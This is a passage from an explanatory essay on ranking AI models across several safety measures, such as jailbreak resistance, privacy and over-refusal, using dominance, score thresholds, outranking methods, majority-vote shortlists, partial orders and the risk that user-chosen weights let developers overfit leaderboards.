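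Yan denies that switching to C would be less rational than keeping A. At the second decision the developer is choosing between A and C, and neither is better. Yan compares letting B affect that choice to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover influence what they do next. Someone who accepts this argument can still follow the rule, because keeping A is also permissible. The rule requires only a record of the rejected models and their scores. The rule matters most when the developer can't go back to B, perhaps because a discounted licence has lapsed. If B is still available, dominance already rules out C.

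Another way to avoid the loss is to keep the current model unless a better one appears. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that people can reasonably keep the status quo when options are incommensurate. This rule would have prevented the developer's first switch. But if "better" means dominance on all nine measures, a developer who started with any of the 12 models on the DeepSight front would never switch to another model in the table.

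### Minimum scores

The simplest way to shorten a front is for the operator or buyer to set a minimum score on one or more measures, drop every model that falls short, and apply dominance to the rest. Three of the aiXamine measures show the effect.

| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy | Avoiding over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 98.5 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
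| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 94.4 |
| Gemma4-26B | 72.7 | 70.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 91.1 | 94.4 |

Suppose a buyer requires a score of at least 70 for jailbreak resistance. GPT-4o fails, although it has the best privacy score. Claude-4.5 dominates Gemma4-26B, so the buyer is left with Claude-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

Removing dominated models before applying the minimum would leave the same three models. If a dominated model passes the minimum, the model that dominates it passes too, because it scores at least as well on everything. A minimum can therefore remove models from the front but cannot add any.

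When a buyer sets minimum scores, every model can fail, whereas a ranking always puts some model first, even if none is good enough. For example, none of the five would pass if the buyer required 95 for jailbreak resistance and 90 for avoiding over-refusal.

The main drawback of minimums is that a tiny difference at the cut-off decides whether a model passes. Gemini 3 passes by 0.3 points. If the test were a sample of 500 prompts, a score of 70 would have a standard error of about two points, and a model whose true score was exactly 70 would fail about half the time. A cautious buyer can require the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum, while a lenient one can choose to reject only models whose whole interval lies below it. Minimums also give developers no reason to improve a score once it is safely above the cut-off.

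### Ordering the measures without exact weights

Someone who can't give exact weights may still say that a point on the privacy score counts at least as much as a point on the over-refusal score. This rules out every set of weights that gives privacy less weight than over-refusal. One model then ranks above another if its weighted sum is at least as high under every remaining set of weights and higher under at least one.

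Only the sets of weights at the corners of the permitted region need to be checked. The gap between two weighted sums changes at a constant rate as the weights move in any direction, so it is smallest at a corner. Here the region has three corners: all the weight on jailbreak resistance, all of it on privacy, and half each on privacy and over-refusal.

| Model | All jailbreak resistance | All privacy | Half privacy, half over-refusal |
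|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 98.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 79.8 |

Claude-4.5 has the highest score at every corner, so it comes first under all the permitted weights. This single restriction on the weights reduces the front from three models to one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 remain unranked against each other because GPT-5 scores higher than Gemini 3 at two corners and lower at the third.

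The result depends on what the buyer means by "counts at least as much". Among the top 20 aiXamine models, privacy scores span 42.7 points and over-refusal scores span 27.2. If the buyer means that going from the worst score to the best matters at least as much for privacy as for over-refusal, a point of privacy could have as little as 0.64 times the weight of a point of over-refusal. Claude-4.5 would still beat GPT-5 under all the permitted weights, but it would lose to Gemini 3 under some of them unless the buyer also gave a point of jailbreak resistance at least an eighth as much weight as a point of over-refusal.

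The method can compare more pairs of models when the buyer can rank all the measures by importance. Suppose the order for the nine aiXamine measures is jailbreak resistance, privacy, hallucination, safety alignment, code security, fairness, over-refusal, misleading wording and unusual styles, with a point on each measure counting at least as much as a point on the next. The corners are then the first measure alone, the average of the first two, and so on up to the average of all nine. On the raw scores, none of the ten pairs among the five models is comparable. With this order, five pairs are, and only Claude-4.5 and GPT-5 remain unbeaten. Claude-4.5 leads at the corners that use up to six measures, and GPT-5 leads at those that use seven or more.

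Another buyer may put the measures in a different order and get a different shortlist. Someone who finds any order hard to defend can use a method that doesn't need one, such as the GSD-front.

### Outranking methods

Decision analysts have developed outranking methods, which can leave two options incomparable. The French researcher Bernard Roy published the first ELECTRE method in 1968. In a version with a veto, model A outranks model B if the measures on which A is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, and B does not lead A by more than a set margin, the veto, on any measure. If neither model outranks the other, they are incomparable. If each outranks the other, they are treated as equally good.

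The weights here work like votes. They don't set how many points on one measure make up for a point on another, so rescaling a measure doesn't affect them as long as the veto threshold is rescaled too.

Suppose each measure gets one vote in comparing the three remaining models, and a model needs at least 60% of the votes to rank above another. Claude-4.5 leads GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on jailbreak resistance and privacy, and GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 on the same two. Each of the three leads has two-thirds of the votes, which is enough. On over-refusal, however, Claude-4.5 is 5.6 points behind GPT-5 and 12.1 behind Gemini 3, and GPT-5 is 6.5 behind Gemini 3. The outcome depends on which of these gaps, if any, are large enough to trigger the veto.

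| Veto (points) | Outranking relations | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | All three |
| 6 | Claude-4.5 over GPT-5 | Claude-4.5, Gemini 3 |
| 10 | Claude-4.5 over GPT-5, GPT-5 over Gemini 3 | Claude-4.5, Gemini 3 |
| 15 | Claude-4.5 over both, GPT-5 over Gemini 3 | Claude-4.5 |

The first ELECTRE method chooses its shortlist so that no model on it outranks another and every model left off is outranked by one on the list. With a veto of 10 points, Claude-4.5 outranks GPT-5 and GPT-5 outranks Gemini 3, but the veto stops Claude-4.5 from outranking Gemini 3. The relation isn't transitive, so it isn't a partial order. The shortlist is odd as a result, because GPT-5 drops out when Claude-4.5 outranks it, while Gemini 3 stays on even though GPT-5 outranks it.

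A veto makes sense for a buyer who thinks a large enough deficit on one measure should block a comparison regardless of the scores on the others. But the buyer has to choose the margin, and the choice between 10 and 15 points determines whether Gemini 3 is on the list. Later versions of ELECTRE replace sharp cut-offs with gradual ones, which need more settings.

PROMETHEE, which the Belgian researcher Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, uses the size of each lead. The analyst chooses how to convert leads into values from 0 to 1. In this example, a lead of 10 points or more counts as 1, and smaller leads count in proportion, so 5.6 points count as 0.56. The weighted sum of these values for A's leads over B measures the strength of the case for A over B. Each model then gets two scores: the average strength of the case for it over each other model, and the average strength of the case for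 each other model over it.

PROMETHEE I gives each model two scores: how strongly it outperforms the other models, and how strongly they outperform it. It ranks A above B if A does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. If A does better on one score and worse on the other, the two models are incomparable.

| Model | Case for, equal weights | Case against, equal weights | Case for, over-refusal doubled | Case against, over-refusal doubled |
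|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

With equal weights, the method gives a full ranking, with Claude-4.5 first, GPT-5 second and Gemini 3 third. When over-refusal counts double, Claude-4.5 still ranks above Gemini 3, but GPT-5 is incomparable with both. GPT-5 has the lowest score in its favor and the lowest score against it, because its results fall between the other two models' results on all three measures. A related method, PROMETHEE II, subtracts the score against each model from the score in its favor, which puts GPT-5 last.

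This kind of incomparability depends on which other models are in the table. If the buyer removes Gemini 3 and keeps over-refusal at double weight, Claude-4.5's case against GPT-5 has a strength of 0.44 and GPT-5's case against Claude-4.5 has 0.28, so Claude-4.5 now ranks first. With only two models, the case for one is also the case against the other, so PROMETHEE I always ranks or ties them.

### Shortlists from majority votes

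A pairwise majority needs no margins, but it can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues propose a series of checks for reporting as much of a ranking as the majority results support. The operator first checks whether the rankings fit a pattern that rules out cycles, such as single-peakedness. If they don't, the operator continues as follows.

1. Check directly whether the majority results form a consistent ranking. If they do, publish it.
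2. If not, check whether one model beats all the others, and name it as the winner.
3. If no model does, find the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Publish that group as a shortlist, together with the conflicting results inside it.

Voting theorists call the group in the last step the Smith set. The user can then choose from the list by their own priority, for instance by taking the most accurate model.

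Gordienko and colleagues tried the checks on results from HELM, PMLB and OpenML. The HELM results cover the same sets of models and subjects as their earlier tests, with accuracy, time and output length treated as the voters. The PMLB results compare six classifiers on accuracy and two kinds of robustness. The OpenML results cover the seven classifiers from the GSD-front study.

| Collection | Cases | Fit a pattern | Full ranking | One model beats all others |
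|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

The last column includes the cases with a full ranking. Of the 19 OpenML data sets without a winner, 18 had a shortlist of fewer than seven classifiers, which is a lenient threshold, since a shortlist of six would count.

Winners were also more stable than full rankings. Gordienko and colleagues redrew the questions behind the 3,825 HELM rankings and recalculated all three measures. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the redraws, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. When each model's running time could vary by 10% in either direction, the winner was certain to remain the winner in 86% of cases, and the whole ranking was certain to stay the same in 67%.

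The last step can keep models that a buyer should reject. Claude-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o form a cycle on jailbreak resistance, privacy and code security, so the shortlist must include all three. It must also include Gemini 3, which beats GPT-4o on jailbreak resistance and code security, and Gemma4-26B for the same reason. The shortlist then contains all five models, even though GPT-5 scores higher than Gemini 3 on all three measures. Removing dominated models first would drop Gemini 3, but the other four would still form one group.

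Unlike the arena method for the top places, a shortlist of this kind doesn't try to represent different groups of users.

### One partial order per task

The checks for a majority ranking combine the measures on each data set. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) instead leaves two optimizers unranked against each other when the measures conflict. Optimizers are algorithms that search for good settings when a program trains a model or solves another numerical problem. For each test problem, the paper applies dominance to several measures, such as speed and final performance, to get one partial order. A set of 20 problems produces 20 partial orders, and the method describes how these vary.

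It does so with a depth function, which gives a high value to an order near the middle of the collection and a low value to an unusual one. An order lies between others if it includes every relation they all share and no relation they all lack. For example, suppose one test puts only A above B, and another ranks A first, B second and C third. An order that puts A above both B and C, but leaves B and C unranked against each other, lies between them. The depth of an order is the weighted share of small groups of observed orders that it lies between, including groups it belongs to. The definition leaves out groups that add nothing to what smaller groups already cover.

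Rodemann and Blocher tried this on DeepOBS, a set of eight problems in training neural networks, with three standard optimizers. The most typical order had a depth of 0.65. The most unusual had a depth of 0.29 and came from training an older type of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimizer beat the other two, which are refinements of it. They suspect the network's age is the reason, since the other seven problems use more modern designs. Averaging over the eight problems would have combined that result with the others.

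A larger test compared 11 optimizers on 21 problems. Twenty of the 21 orders were different, and depth ranged only from 0.11 to 0.21, so no order was typical. In a further analysis that used running times for problems of six sizes, the three most central orders had little in common. All three placed random search below everything else, one method above only random search, and two more above those but below the remaining seven. They had no ordering in common among the top seven. Rodemann and Blocher therefore question whether it is reasonable to rank these 11 optimizers fully, as an earlier study had done.

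Safety tests could use the same approach, with prompt categories in place of problems and misuse resistance and over-refusal as the measures. A category with an unusual order, perhaps medical advice, should have its own table. The method can be slow, taking about a second on DeepOBS but about seven hours on the larger test. It also describes only the problems tested and can't yet predict the order on a new one. Which order counts as typical depends on the problems chosen, so an operator who adds five near-copies of a fraud test would make the order of models on that test look more typical.

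Neither Rodemann and Blocher nor Gordienko and colleagues tested whether readers understand partial orders or shortlists better than ranks. A diagram with unranked models may well confuse a buyer used to numbered lists, and some readers will mistake a model's height on the page for its rank.

### Letting users set the weights

Operators can also let readers choose the weights. A website could show a slider for each measure and recalculate the ranking as readers move them, so that a hospital and a software company each get a ranking that suits them. A less obvious drawback is that this makes the test less reliable.

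Developers tend to keep changes that raise their models' scores on a test, and some of those gains are luck with the particular questions. A leaderboard with one score limits this problem if developers respond only to clear new records, because they then learn little from most submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when there are many ways to come first.

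Suppose a developer submits three models in turn, with error rates on two measures of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, their average error rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so only the second model sets a new record after the first. If users may choose any weights, the third also sets a record for users who care mainly about the second measure. The developer learns more about the hidden questions from each new record.

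Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test questions an operator needs so that the best score under any chosen weights stays accurate after k submissions, even if developers adapt each one to earlier results. With a fixed number of measures, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to log k. If the number of measures grows at least as fast as a certain multiple of log k, it grows in proportion to √k. Between these two cases, it rises exponentially with the number of measures. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore doubles the number of questions needed in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second. These are worst-case results, and they don't establish how many questions a particular leaderboard needs.

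They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten measures each. The attacker built thousands of routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two existing models, and made each choice at random. The attacker then combined the routers that had scored well into one final router by majority vote. Its advantage came from lucky matches between prompts and models, so it should vanish on new questions.

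The single-score leaderboard showed the attacker a router's average only when that average set a record. The Pareto-front leaderboard showed the attacker a router's score on every measure unless an earlier submission dominated that router. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on a fresh set.

| Benchmark | False winners, single score (%) | False winners, Pareto front (%) |
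|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0 | 93.2 |
| LiveBench | 76.0 | 88.4 |
| HELM Lite | 0.8 | 99.2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2 | 100.0 |
| Average | 48.5 | 95.2 |

No final router came first on the fresh questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other three, far more than an operator would accept from an honest developer. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The single-score figures are also high on three of the four benchmarks, so a plain ranking is also vulnerable to this attack.

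Removing the sliders wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone can calculate a weighted average from published columns. The theoretical result therefore also applies to leaderboards that print a score for every measure. It even applies to leaderboards that name only the winner under each set of weights. An operator who wants to keep separate columns can limit submissions, replace the questions regularly or hold back small improvements. On HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 93.2% to 66.8% when a result was published only if it beat all earlier ones by more than half a percentage point under at least one weighting. With a single score, the same margin cut the rate to 8.4%. Larger margins reduced false winners further, but can keep real improvements off the leaderboard.

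Allowing fewer sets of weights can also help. If users may compare models on only one measure at a time, the requirement reaches the √k level only when there are about as many measures as submissions. A rule that privacy must count at least as much as over-refusal would also narrow the choice, although Allouah and Duchi don't calculate how much this would lower the requirement. Any such limit leaves out users with other priorities, such as a service for which needless refusals matter more than privacy.
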